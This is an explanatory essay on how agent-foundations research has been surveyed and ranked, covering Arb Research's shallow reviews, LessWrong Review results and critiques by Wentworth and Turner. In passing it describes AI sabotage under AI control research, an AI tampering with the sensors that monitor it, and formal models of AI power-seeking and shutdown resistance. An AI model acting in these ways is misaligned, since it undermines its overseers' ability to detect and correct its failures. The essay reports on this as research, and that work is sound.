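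In its entry on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes a planned mathematical theory of agents that would cover both humans and the AI systems people want. The theory would define what it means for two such agents to be aligned and translate between their ways of describing the world. It would then yield requirements for training an AI. The entry's one-sentence theory of change is that repairing the formal theory of knowledge will show how to avoid deep problems in training.

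Arb Research's entry on the agenda matches it to three orthodox problems: human values are hard to specify, goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, and people may be unable to negotiate as equals with a superintelligence. The entry lists the worst case as the agenda's target. It names Kosoy and two colleagues, estimates a staff of three, gives four funders, including the UK's AI Security Institute, and links to one critique, by David Matolcsi.

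The outputs include the papers "Ambiguous Online Learning" and "Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making". A regret bound limits how much worse a learner does than it would have done with the best available strategy. The list also contains an explanation of why alignment might need infra-Bayesianism and a further post developing the theory, whose introduction was among the 2020 Review's winners. It also includes LessWrong's index page for posts about infra-Bayesianism, which is useful but isn't research.

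The entry is a good introduction to the agenda, but someone deciding whether to fund it would still have to find out which training problems the theory is supposed to prevent and how a regret bound would help. The programme has been very small for several years, with an estimated two people in the 2023 edition and three in both later editions. All three editions cite the same critic, Matolcsi, who is also the only critic listed for another of the nine theory entries in 2025, so informed criticism of this kind of work may depend on very few people.

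### Agency theory in three editions

The 2023 survey listed eight entries under "Understanding agency", including shard theory, causal models of agents, and attempts to describe the boundary between an agent and its environment and to measure optimisation. The staff estimates for seven of the entries total 18 to 22 people, and the eighth had no estimate.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) has six entries under the same heading. It drops three from the previous edition and adds one for a small group around Alex Altair, which was trying to define ideas such as agency mathematically. It also switches to broad ranges for most staff estimates, usually 1–10. The total for the six could therefore be anywhere from 6.5 to 42.5 people, so the two editions don't show whether the area grew or shrank.

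Altair's group had an estimated two staff and $60,000 in publicly announced funding, and its entry described its outputs as "mostly exposition but it's early days". Most entries answered the question about orthodox problems by naming one or two from the list. The template did not suit this group's answer, a quotation explaining that the group hoped to understand the nature of the problems so that other agendas could avoid or solve them more easily. Soares had defended MIRI's research to Dewey in much the same way.

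In 2025 Arb Research dropped the "Understanding agency" heading. "Agent foundations" became one of nine entries in a section on theory, and its list of names included all five people from Altair's group. Arb Research said that it now grouped agendas more by type of solution and less by the charisma of their leaders. Shard theory had no entry of its own, and the 2024 review had already described it as more of an experimental agenda than before. The fall from eight agency entries to one therefore reflects the new classification more than a change in the research.

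The 2024 survey left out MIRI because the organisation itself had changed. "MIRI is a policy org now," the survey said, which put its work outside the scope of a technical review. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists MIRI under agent foundations with ten staff and gives 2024 as its year of closure. MIRI had not closed, so the date must refer to the end of its technical programme. Neither document says whether the programme had failed, though a reader could easily take the closure date to mean that it had.

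The nine theory entries of 2025 were all small. The table gives Arb Research's own estimates of staff and its counts of outputs.

| Entry | Subject | Staff | Outputs | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | What agents, optimisation and concepts are | No estimate | 10 | 0 |
| Tiling agents | How an AI could modify itself and keep its goals | 1–10 | 4 | 0 |
| High-actuation spaces | Describing an AI's goals without relying on the hardware or computation beneath them | 1–10 | 7 | 0 |
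| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety process would work given enough resources | 5–10 | 4 | 1 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations that predict when a neural network will behave in extreme ways | 1–10 | 5 | 1 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Formal models of power-seeking and shutdown | 1–10 | 10 | 1 |
| Other corrigibility | Obstacles to building AI that accepts correction | 1–10 | 9 | 0 |
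| Natural abstractions | Concepts that different minds share | 1–10 | 10 | 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The outputs listed under "Agent foundations" show that the subject was still active. They include "Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence", by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, on the difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant had illustrated with Emmy. But of the eight people named in the entry, only Altair is credited by name on any of these outputs. Demski's recent work appears under "Tiling agents", and Sam Eisenstat's appears under "Natural abstractions". Someone using the eight names to decide whom to contact about agent foundations would miss Wyeth, who is credited on four of the outputs, more than any other author.

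The lack of critiques is more misleading. Open Philanthropy's reviewers, as well as Dewey and Richard Ngo, had published doubts about this kind of research, but the entry mentions none of them. By contrast, the entry on natural abstractions links to Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique and three others. On the survey website's *Methodology* page, Arb Research explains that it looked for critiques through LessWrong links, academic citations and manual searches, and warns that its coverage is probably "severely lacking". Earlier editions were no better. In 2024, only one of the six agency entries, shard theory, had direct critiques.

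### Errors and corrections

The survey writers said openly that they spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025, and that they were not specialists in almost any of the subjects. At two hours each, the roughly 70 agendas in the 2025 survey would have taken about 140 hours. In the comments on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, one researcher said they had written an opinionated assessment of someone else's agenda about three times, and that each had taken something like 100 hours, which was only long enough to explain clearly why they disagreed. Dewey had also needed about 100 hours to study MIRI's agenda.

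A survey can make up for some of this if the people it describes correct it. In a comment on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, one researcher explained that MIRI had not funded work on "catastrophic Goodhart", which concerns what can go wrong when an AI optimises an imperfect measure of what people want. The researcher also said that the work belonged under optimisation instead of a project on how goal-directed agents think, and it now appears under optimisation. A year later, a researcher whose agenda had been in the 2023 edition commented on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* that the agenda was missing, and the authors added a section for it.

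The worst known error came in 2025. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that funds its own alignment research, reported that the three outputs listed for its agenda had invented titles, although the links led to real work. The entry also cited a nonexistent critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", with an obvious placeholder as its web address. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible and did not know how many other entries had the same fault.

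Arb Research had used language models to collect, filter and sort links, and for some of the formatting. It said it gave them one simple task at a time and "closely watched and reviewed" the results. It also told a reader that its own team had written the whole review. Whatever produced the false titles, nobody checked that entry properly before publication. Arb Research has since corrected the entry, and its page on the survey's website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, now lists the three papers that the commenter supplied and no critiques.

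The invented critique matters more than the wrong titles, because readers who followed the links would still have found AE Studio's real papers. Critiques are almost the only part of an entry where readers can learn what might be wrong with an agenda, and the survey attributed this one to a critic who did not exist.

The 2025 survey contains smaller errors too. One entry credits a paper on "inoculation prompting", a method of training language models, to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. Another mistakenly credits the same paper to Said Boulite and colleagues, even though that entry lists Wichers among the people working on its subject.

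Arb Research asked ten friends in AI safety to review a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. It thanks Kosoy and Wentworth, among others, for their help, which is some reassurance about the entries on their agendas. It thanks none of the eight people listed under "Agent foundations" by name, although the acknowledgements end with "and others". Altair or Demski could probably have supplied the missing author and critics in an hour.

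### Counting without judging

The 2024 survey says that it does not comment on quality. Someone had told the authors not to publish it because its length would fool people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. They disagreed, but warned readers that "activity is not the same as progress". An entry in such a survey is therefore decent evidence that somebody has recently worked on an agenda and that the authors could describe its purpose, but not that a theorem is correct, that a definition is the right one, or that the theory of change would work.

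The surveys sometimes list criticism of an agenda among its outputs. The 2024 survey listed Max Harms's proposal to make accepting correction an AI's only goal, which he calls CAST. In 2025 Arb Research listed "Serious Flaws in CAST", also by Harms, under the same agenda. Finding flaws in one's own proposal is valuable and worth recording, but someone who only counted outputs would score the proposal and its problems as two successes. "Obstacles in ARC's research agenda", by Matolcsi, also appears among the outputs of the agenda it criticises.

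Counting outputs also makes theory look minor. The nine theory entries of 2025 have 65 outputs between them, while two entries on interpretability have 77. Experimental papers are easier to produce in large numbers because a team can test a method on a new model or behaviour, whereas a theorist may spend years on one definition. Some counts are also inflated. Arb Research's list of 57 outputs from attempts to make AI models misbehave includes at least two items twice.

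Estimates of staff numbers are also hard to compare. The growth analysis puts the whole field of technical AI safety at 620 full-time staff in 2025. Arb Research estimates more than 500 for just one approach, adjusting models' behaviour through training. Developers' own teams do most of that work. The two sources evidently define the field differently, so dividing the number of theorists by either total would give a meaningless share.

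A low headcount can also support opposite conclusions about an agenda. If three people work on it, other researchers may have considered it and judged it hopeless, or they may have stayed away because it is difficult and offers few jobs. A donor looking for neglected work would have reason to fund the agenda in the second case but not the first, and cannot tell from the headcount which case applies.

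Theory looks better when agendas are compared by which orthodox problems they would help solve. *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches 29 agendas in the survey to the problem of goals that fail to carry over to new situations, but only six to the tendency of goal-directed agents to resist correction. Four of those six are theory entries, including "Agent foundations". Theory also supplies two of the three agendas matched to the problem of negotiating with a superintelligence. A funder who started from the problems would therefore find theorists working on some that few other people work on. But the matches are guesses about what an agenda would achieve if it succeeded, and a problem on the list may itself be unimportant.

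The yearly format also disadvantages slow research. In a comment on the 2023 edition, a sceptic asked whether the field had produced even one genuine new proof in more than ten years, or only "lenses" and subjective views. Garrabrant and colleagues had published such a proof, on logical induction, in 2016, but a reader would not learn of it from a survey limited to one year's outputs.

Arb Research acknowledges the bias towards work that outsiders can easily understand and check. It tries to include early or hard-to-read research, but says that "in general we fail" and that it mostly captures problems that someone could already write a paper about. It also says that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence that they are irrelevant.

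The 2025 survey ends with a passage from Demski about a development that its template misses because it was neither a paper nor a new member of staff. Demski describes research partners slowly drifting apart over a decade because of what he calls matters of taste. In the spring of that year, this seemed to change. He gave much the same talk he had been giving for months, and a conversation about it with Garrabrant suddenly affected his own research. Over the next few weeks, he came to feel that he and his usual colleagues had reached a shared understanding. If he was right, this may have been the most important development in agent foundations that year.

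No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but the 2025 edition covered work up to 30 November 2025, so one on the same schedule would hardly be due yet. Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year and expects that compiling such a detailed list by hand will eventually become impractical. Soon after the 2025 edition came out, a team member said they were considering replacing the annual survey with a continuously updated one.

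## What the votes rewarded, from the 2021 Review to the present

The survey writers mostly described research agendas without judging them. LessWrong users kept judging individual posts, and by early 2026 they had voted on posts from four more years. A LessWrong page calls the Review "kind of like our site's peer review process". "Embedded Agents" won the first Review, but no piece of agency theory has won since.

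### More voters, but few reviews

The Review grew considerably after its early years, although fewer people voted on the posts of 2024 than on those of 2023.

| Posts from | Results published | Posts written | Nominated | On the final list | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | February 2023 | 4,506 | 452 | 149 | 238 |
| 2022 | February 2024 | 5,330 | 579 | 161 | 333 |
| 2023 | February 2025 | 6,264 | 662 | 214 | 408 |
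| 2024 | February 2026 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 363 |

For 2021, the final list contains every nominated post that received a review. For the later years, a post also needed a positive vote total. The organisers counted 209 such posts for 2023, but their published list has 214.

*Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that users nominated 579 posts, which they could now do just by casting a preliminary vote. Of these, 363 received at least two votes and became eligible for review. Only 168 of those got a review and went on to the final vote. The other 195 dropped out, regardless of how many people had voted for them. Getting a review is probably hardest for specialised work, because a difficult post may have several admirers but nobody willing to assess it in public.

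Even the finalists had few reviews. Users wrote 227 that year, and each of the 168 finalists needed at least one, so at least 109 finalists, nearly two-thirds, had exactly one. Authors could also review their own posts. The organisers gave prizes of $50 to $200 to 31 reviews, and one researcher won prizes for reviewing two of their own posts.

Readers discussed another problem in the comments on *Are we full of bullshit?*, the December 2025 post that opened the Review of 2024's posts. A post with no reviews can't reach the final vote, so even a hostile first review helps it qualify. Critics therefore have a reason to keep quiet until someone else has praised the post. The commenter who pointed this out suggested letting reviewers mark a review as critical so that it wouldn't count towards eligibility. A member of the team added that any review also returns a post to the front page, where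 people who liked it may see it and vote.

Another reader wanted an "anti-review" to find posts that had been popular but turned out to be false or confused. Someone suggested in reply that the existing results could do this, since anyone could look for posts with high karma and a poor result in the Review. Elliott Thornley's "There are no coherence theorems" fits that description. It has the same karma as the Yudkowsky essay it argues against, but it came 200th in the Review of 2023's posts. However, a low rank does not show that voters found an error, since they may have thought the post was correct but unimportant, or not voted on it at all.

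Most voters voted on only a few posts. Of the 408 people who voted on the posts of 2023, 161 cast the six votes the organisers had asked for, as did 135 of 363 the following year. In both years, more than 60% of voters gave an opinion on five or fewer of around 200 posts. The final ranking therefore combines votes on many small, different selections of posts, and hardly anyone compared all the agency posts with one another.

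### Where agency theory finished

A very short post, "Strong Evidence is Common", won the 2021 Review. It argues that everyday events often justify large changes of belief. For example, hearing a stranger's name can make you nearly certain of something you had almost no chance of guessing. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, won the 2022 Review. The 2023 winner was "AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion", about how to get useful work safely from an AI model that may be trying to sabotage that work. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes long essays on AI and human values, won the 2024 Review and had six posts in the top 50.

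LessWrong doesn't keep separate results for agency theory, so those posts have to be picked out by hand. It published books of the winners from the first three Reviews, and now displays each year's top 50 posts online. *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) lists the display's six categories: Rationality, Optimization, World, Practical, AI Strategy and Technical AI Safety.

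In the table below, a post counts as agency theory if it is mainly about what an agent is, or how an ideal one would reason, decide, bargain or form concepts. Explanations, defences and critiques of such work also count. Posts mainly about particular trained models, human psychology or the general case for worrying about AI do not count. The table includes every post in the top 50 that meets this test, and some that ranked lower. LessWrong numbers its results from zero, so each rank here is one higher than the published number.

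| Year | Rank | Post | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22 | "The Plan" | Sets out John Wentworth's plan to clear up confusions about agency before trying to have AI learn human values |
| 2021 | 24 | "Finite Factored Sets" | Works out which events come before others from patterns of statistical independence, without starting from a fixed list of variables |
| 2021 | 25 | "Selection Theorems" | Proposes proving what kinds of agents evolution, training or markets tend to produce |
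| 2021 | 51 | "Infra-Bayesian physicalism" | Gives a formal theory of how an agent can reason about a physical world that contains the agent itself |
| 2021 | 71 | "Agency in Conway's Game of Life" | Asks whether a small pattern in a simple simulated world could take control of a much larger region |
| 2021 | 105 | "The Telephone Theorem" | Describes which information survives as it passes along a chain of variables |
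| 2021 | 106 | "Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem" | Repairs an old argument that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls |
| 2021 | 123 | "Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior" | Argues that the advantages of consistent preferences push AI systems towards pursuing goals |
| 2022 | 17 | "Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority" | Defends a betting rule under which each of an agent's hypotheses controls a share of its money |
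| 2022 | 21 | "Threat-Resistant Bargaining Megapost" | Proposes a way to divide the gains from a deal that does not reward threats |
| 2022 | 27 | "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things" | Argues that an AI with a sophisticated decision theory would not therefore cooperate with humans |
| 2022 | 42 | "Why Agent Foundations?" | Argues that alignment needs definitions exact enough to hold up when a powerful system optimises for them |
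| 2022 | 85 | "Impossibility results for unbounded utilities" | Proves that an agent whose values have no upper limit must break some plausible rule of rational choice |
| 2022 | 109 | "Logical induction for software engineers" | Explains the logical induction algorithm as a set of software components |
| 2022 | 149 | "Open technical problem: A Quinean proof of Löb's theorem" | Asks for a simpler proof of a theorem about self-reference that agency theorists often use |
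| 2023 | 14 | "Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques" | Reconstructs and criticises Wentworth's programme |
| 2023 | 17 | "Natural Latents: The Math" | Gives the programme a new mathematical basis that allows for approximation |
| 2023 | 47 | "The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023" | Reports on Vanessa Kosoy's planned mathematical theory of agents |
| 2023 | 57 | "FixDT" | Has an agent choose among beliefs about its own actions that would make themselves true |
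| 2023 | 70 | "Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem" | Gives a simpler proof that certain programs will cooperate |
| 2023 | 79 | "Why Not Subagents?" | Argues that agents with incomplete preferences often have reason to make them more complete |
| 2023 | 86 | "Teleosemantics!" | Explores the idea that what a belief means depends on what it is for |
| 2023 | 200 | "There are no coherence theorems" | Disputes the claim that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies |

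Agency theory had three posts in the top 50 for 2021, four for 2022 and three for 2023. None of them reached the top ten. Carlsmith alone had more posts in the top 50 for 2024 than agency theory had in any of those three years.

The totals depend partly on which posts count as agency posts. "Introduction to abstract entropy" (30th in 2022) explains a mathematical idea useful for studying optimisation, and "The shard theory of human values" (49th) offers an account of where people's values come from. "Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth" (23rd) argues that powerful optimisation can be dangerous even in a system that nobody would call an agent. Including these three would raise the 2022 total from four to seven, but the highest-ranked agency posts would still be well below first place.

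Posts about agency theory were a small share of the top 50, but they were also a small share of the ballot, so voters didn't necessarily mark them down. By the same test, roughly 40 of the 524 posts on the lists for 2021 to 2023 were about agency theory. Ten of them (25%) reached a top 50, compared with 150 of all 524 (29%). If voters had paid no attention to subject, about 11 agency posts would have made it, and a difference of one is well within the uncertainty of the classification. This comparison covers only posts that somebody had already nominated and reviewed, so it leaves out theoretical work that didn't get that far.

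The ten successful posts also came from a small group. Wentworth wrote or co-wrote four of them, and a fifth examines his programme. Garrabrant wrote two more. If Wentworth had posted elsewhere, agency theory would have looked much weaker in these results, even if everyone else's research had been the same.

### Mathematics, explanation and machine learning

*Voting Results for the 2023 Review* suggests that voters would support theory presented without stories or drawings. "Natural Latents: The Math", a mathematical exposition by Wentworth and Lorell, ranked just ahead of "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector", an experiment in changing a language model's behaviour by adjusting its internal calculations. The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner ranked three places above "Natural Latents". Earlier posts from the same programme as "Natural Latents" had ranked much lower: *Voting Results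 for the 2021 Review* puts the Telephone Theorem 105th, and two posts on testing whether different minds form similar concepts 90th and 120th.

The programme may have risen because its mathematics improved, because the critique had made it easier to understand, or because voters had become more familiar with Wentworth. The rankings aren't enough to tell which, but voters rewarded both the theory and a severe critique of it in the same year.

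"Logical induction for software engineers" finished 109th, even though it was written for people outside the specialism. Wentworth's "Why Agent Foundations?" finished 42nd in the same year. Wentworth's post gives a general reason to do this kind of research, whereas the logical induction post explains one of its best-known results. A reader could accept Wentworth's argument without knowing whether any existing theorem provides the kind of definition he wants.

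Technical posts did not rank simply by their importance in machine learning. "Toy Models of Superposition", a paper from the AI company Anthropic on how a neural network can represent more features than it has neurons, came 73rd for 2022. "Towards Monosemanticity", which describes a method for separating such features in a small language model, came 74th for 2023. "FixDT" and "Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem", both fairly specialised pieces of agency theory, ranked higher that year. LessWrong users had posted both Anthropic papers as links to work hosted elsewhere, and some voters may have been less inclined to vote for a link than for an essay written for the site.

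Experiments sometimes did much better. "A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking" came 31st for 2022. It analyses a small network that first memorises arithmetic examples and later learns a general method. "Causal Scrubbing", a way to test explanations of what a network is doing, came 34th. Both finished behind posts about bargaining and decision theory, but well ahead of the explanation of logical induction.

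Voters also ranked some of the surveys and critiques that others were using to judge alignment research. Soares's "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge" came 14th for 2022, and Larsen and Lifland's more descriptive survey came 56th. The first *Shallow review* came 46th for 2023. Soares gave readers a strong opinion to agree or disagree with, and his post's high rank is not evidence that his verdicts were correct.

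Voters lost much of their interest in the long dispute over coherence theorems. Rohin Shah's critique had been among the top 15 posts of 2018, but Grace's reply came 123rd for 2021 and Thornley's post 200th for 2023. "Why Not Subagents?", a constructive post on incomplete preferences, did better at 79th. It describes an agent with such preferences as a committee whose members can veto one another, then argues that the members could often benefit from making a deal in advance. After enough such deals, the committee would behave more like an agent with one complete set of preferences. This argument matters for Thornley's shutdown proposal whatever one thinks of the theorems, because the proposal requires an AI's preferences to stay incomplete.

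Small differences in rank mean very little. "Infra-Bayesian physicalism" missed the top 50 for 2021 by one place, and the team had trusted the first Review's ranking only to within about ten places. The average finalist received about 19 votes for 2021 and 30 for 2022, compared with a median of 17 in the first Review, so chance probably affected the later rankings somewhat less. But there is still no good reason to treat 47th place as a success and 51st as a failure, even though only the post in 47th place appears in LessWrong's display.

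### How karma affects the count

For several years, LessWrong gave votes from users with at least 1,000 karma three times the weight of other users' votes. These high-karma users made up 36% of the voters on posts from 2022 but cast 56% of the votes. At triple weight, they would have had about 79% of the influence, assuming their votes were as strong on average as other people's.

The organiser thought this arrangement gave too much extra power to people who had just reached 1,000 karma, and no further power to people who had shown good judgement over many more years. For the posts of 2023, LessWrong instead multiplied each Review vote by the user's "Strong Vote power", the weight of that user's strongest ordinary vote. Each extra point of this power takes roughly twice as much karma as the previous one, so users reach about 6 fairly quickly, but most long-term users have only 8 or 9, and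 a few have as much as 14.

The new system multiplies each vote by the user's Strong Vote power. If two established users each give a post a vote of strength 4, one with a power of 6 adds 24 to the post's total, and one with a power of 14 adds 56. Under the old rule, which weighted established users equally, both would have added 12. LessWrong used the new system again for the posts of 2024. In both years, it published only the unmultiplied votes, because the multiplied figures could have revealed who had cast them. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the ranking.

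A reader commenting on *Are we full of bullshit?* raised a related concern that only very active users have read enough posts to spend the full budget of 500 points, which gives them more voting power. The 2022 figures support part of this. The 24 voters with at least 10,000 karma cast an average of 34 votes each, compared with about 10 for voters with less than 1,000 karma. The weighting adds to the high-karma voters' advantage, since they also tend to have the most powerful votes.

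The Review began partly as a check on karma, but it now uses karma to weight each reviewer's vote. It is reasonable to give more weight to people whose contributions other users have valued for years. But the organiser called karma "a pretty messy indicator", and it is especially messy for technical work because users earn it across the whole site. Someone who earned 10,000 karma writing about personal habits has the same voting power on a theorem as someone who earned it proving theorems, and a mathematician who has just joined has much less.

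### Vanessa Kosoy's reviews

Written reviews depend less on a user's general standing, because readers can judge the reasons they give. Ninety-four people reviewed posts from 2024, and the organisers gave Vanessa Kosoy particular credit for keeping the process going. They liked that Kosoy had a coherent, opinionated outlook and chose posts that other reviewers tended to neglect. Kosoy had also written some of the most upvoted reviews in the first Review, six years earlier.

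One of Kosoy's reviews covers a result on linear bandit problems in infra-Bayesianism, the theory for agents whose list of possible worlds may omit the true one. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and finds out only how well its choice turned out. In the linear version, rewards follow a simple mathematical form, which makes it easier to prove how quickly the learner will improve. Kosoy explained that this work had produced the first non-trivial regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners, which are guarantees of this kind.

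Kosoy also set out the result's limits. A later paper that Kosoy co-wrote had slightly improved the bound. Researchers had chosen the linear problem because it was convenient, and still had no efficient algorithm for its infra-Bayesian version, although efficient algorithms exist for the ordinary one. Voters could learn from the review what was new, what had since superseded it and what remained unsolved. Very few other people could have written the review, but Kosoy was assessing Kosoy's own research.

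Kosoy also reviewed a post about how several infra-Bayesian learners interact. The post proposes a new solution concept (a rule for predicting how players in a game will behave) and argues informally that such learners would end up behaving as it predicts. Kosoy called this potentially an important step towards understanding groups of agents, which Kosoy considers one of the most confusing subjects in the theory of agency. Kosoy warned that the review was "hardly impartial", because the post's author had worked under Kosoy's guidance and built on Kosoy's research.

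A journal editor would normally avoid asking a supervisor to referee a student's paper. But infra-Bayesianism is such a small subject that excluding everyone with a personal stake might have left these posts without an expert review, and possibly without any review. Kosoy's disclosure lets readers discount the praise, but it doesn't give them a second opinion from someone who understands the mathematics and would be happy to find a mistake.

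Theorists assessed ideas in similar detail in other reviews of 2024 posts. One reviewer discussed "updateless" agents, which always follow the plan they would have chosen before learning anything, and so keep giving weight to situations they know did not happen. The reviewer agreed with the post that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning eventually requires acting on what it has found out. Richard Ngo reviewed his own post about his doubts over Bayesian reasoning, and described his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality" as an earlier attempt to express them. He no longer thought the essay was very good, but considered it an interesting record of how his views had developed.

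By the time of this Review, Max Harms had published "Serious Flaws in CAST", a criticism of his own proposal for AI that accepts correction. A reviewer still wrote that most people, possibly including Harms, underestimated the importance of his original posts.

A good review can change a vote. One reviewer considered giving a very reluctant +9, the strongest vote available, to a post about neural networks and hidden goals. The post disputes the argument that an AI will probably end up with the wrong goal because many different goals would fit its training. The reviewer later reduced the vote to +1, citing Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher. But one of the organisers said that not many reviews had influenced their own votes that year, so such changes may have been uncommon even among people paying close attention.

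Dissent can also remain visible after the voting ends. When LessWrong promotes a winning post, it displays reviews that have at least 10 karma. Readers who find "AI Control" on the list of winners therefore also see Wentworth's argument against that kind of research, even if they would never look through the comments.

### The Review of 2025's posts

LessWrong does not appear to have opened the Review of 2025's posts by 5 December 2026. The previous four Reviews opened between 1 and 5 December and published their results in the first week or so of February, so any delay is small so far. On the same timetable, nominations would start within days, reviews would run until mid-January, and the final ranking would appear in early February 2027.

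## Two opposite charges of bias

Agency theory got roughly its share of places in the top 50, but that doesn't show whether voters chose the right theory or whether the best work reached the ballot. Two well-known alignment researchers have accused the community of biased judgement, in opposite directions. John Wentworth thinks the field rewards work on easy problems and neglects the hard foundational ones, while Alex Turner thinks forum culture protects abstract theorising from tests it might fail.

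### Wentworth's case against the field

In December 2024 Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. It opens with the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers similarly choose problems they can make progress on over problems that might decide whether humanity survives. He did not try to prove this, saying that it would take hundreds of pages to answer every researcher's defence of their own work. He linked to earlier arguments, including Soares's essay on the hard bits of alignment, and apologised to the people he was insulting. The essay is mostly about how the field got this way.

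His main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice and Bob are newcomers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see Bob's results but can hardly measure whether they help humanity survive. Over time, most of the people left in the field will be doing easy things.

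Wentworth accepts that the easy things could also be the right ones, since selection would favour them whether or not they are right. The model therefore explains why a field might drift toward them, but it can't show that the drift is a mistake.

He adds a psychological explanation for why many newcomers avoid hard problems from the start. In his example, Carol realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, which would hide its failures and prevent anyone from learning from them. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns to an easier problem. Later she may tell herself that the easier problem is a useful step, or that near-term AI will solve the harder one. Most often she doesn't think about the choice, because her friends treat her work as useful.

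Wentworth blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which belong to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks the clubs mostly supply ordinary science students who lack the skill to make a start on the core problems. He would prefer people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, in a mostly separate community like the one he saw at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

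Reviewers of 2024 posts disagreed about the essay. One gave it −4 and guessed that it had earned 328 karma because it was provocative. This reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about things anyone could check, such as the technical backgrounds of people at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The reviewer also said that the field, including many agent foundations approaches, was growing every year, and that much of the "streetlighting" was a sensible preference for problems people could solve. The reviewer thought most of the essay was a complaint that other researchers did not share Wentworth's taste for physics-style work.

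In a shorter review, another reviewer dismissed the essay as "armchair psychologizing" and found its remedy, recruiting smarter people, uninteresting. A third reviewer gave it +4 and found its account of flinching away from hard problems insightful. But this reviewer thought people could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that defining the field by one big problem it must solve was somewhat counterproductive.

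A comment on *The Field of AI Alignment* offered a different reason for the neglect of foundational work. According to the comment, MIRI had developed and promoted the agent foundations agenda, so when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. Wentworth's essay has no evidence that would separate this explanation from its own, that researchers drifted away because the problems were hard to make progress on. Both could be partly right.

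### The median researcher

Wentworth made a more general argument in *The Median Researcher Problem*, also from 2024. He claimed that the ideas that spread through a field are mostly those that appeal to its roughly average researchers. If most people in a field understand statistics poorly, badly analysed papers will spread even though the best researchers can see their flaws. As weak evidence, he cited the gap in average IQ between students in fields whose results often fail to replicate and those in fields whose results hold up. He also noted that people had warned about poor statistics long before the replication crisis without changing what researchers did.

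He concluded that a small, unusually able community could outperform a whole field, and named LessWrong as one that might. His complaint about the alignment field was therefore not aimed at LessWrong's voters. But if, as he argued, average members decide which ideas spread, the ideas LessWrong favours also depend on its average member, who may be good at statistics but unable to follow a theorem about infra-Bayesian learners.

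One reviewer rejected the claim, thinking it more likely that influence in science follows something like an 80/20 pattern, in which a few people publish most of the important papers and train most of the students. Another commenter thought the heads of laboratories mattered more than average researchers. The median voter theorem, a result about elections, depends on every vote counting equally, but the head of a laboratory can forbid bad practices. A third remembered a researcher who knew that their field rested on shaky foundations but said that this was how the game was played. If many researchers were like that, the problem would be incentives rather than ignorance.

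These objections are stronger against Wentworth's account of science than against the same account when applied to the LessWrong Review. The Review does add up votes, although it gives more weight to users with high karma, and nobody loses a grant for voting for an unfashionable theorem.

Another commenter distrusted any story in which the storyteller's own group turned out to be cleverer than everyone else. Academia also has many intelligent people who know statistics, and it is harder to join than a discussion site.

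In the most useful objection for judging theory, a commenter compared science with engineering, where average engineers can tell who the best engineers are because their machines work. The commenter thought that fields with replication problems differ from other fields at least partly in how easily people can see whether the end product is good. Agent foundations produces no machine to look at, so average readers may be quite willing to follow the best theorists and still not know who they are. A reviewer who gave the essay +4 would have given it +9 if Wentworth had argued it better.

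### Turner's case against sheltered theory

Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, made his complaint in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a 2023 thread that invited feedback on the site. He thought alignment theorising was often "a bunch of philosophizing and vibing" that avoided falsification. In his view, theorists could excuse the lack of results by calling the field "pre-paradigmatic" or describing their work as "deconfusion", which means clearing up basic concepts. He did not think it was a coincidence that many of the standard ideas made no predictions that could be tested before AI began to take off. He was also frustrated that people so rarely bet on their views, and said that his own attempt to agree on a bet with Soares had failed.

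As a test, a commenter who had joined these discussions in 2019 imagined a robot that cleans a room as its owner intends, without breaking any vases. Judging by a 2019 blog post, this would solve a substantial part of what people then called the alignment problem. The commenter expected many LessWrong users to reply that they had never thought this part was hard. Others in the thread thought something similar had already happened with GPT-4, which was mostly good at working out what people wanted and doing it.

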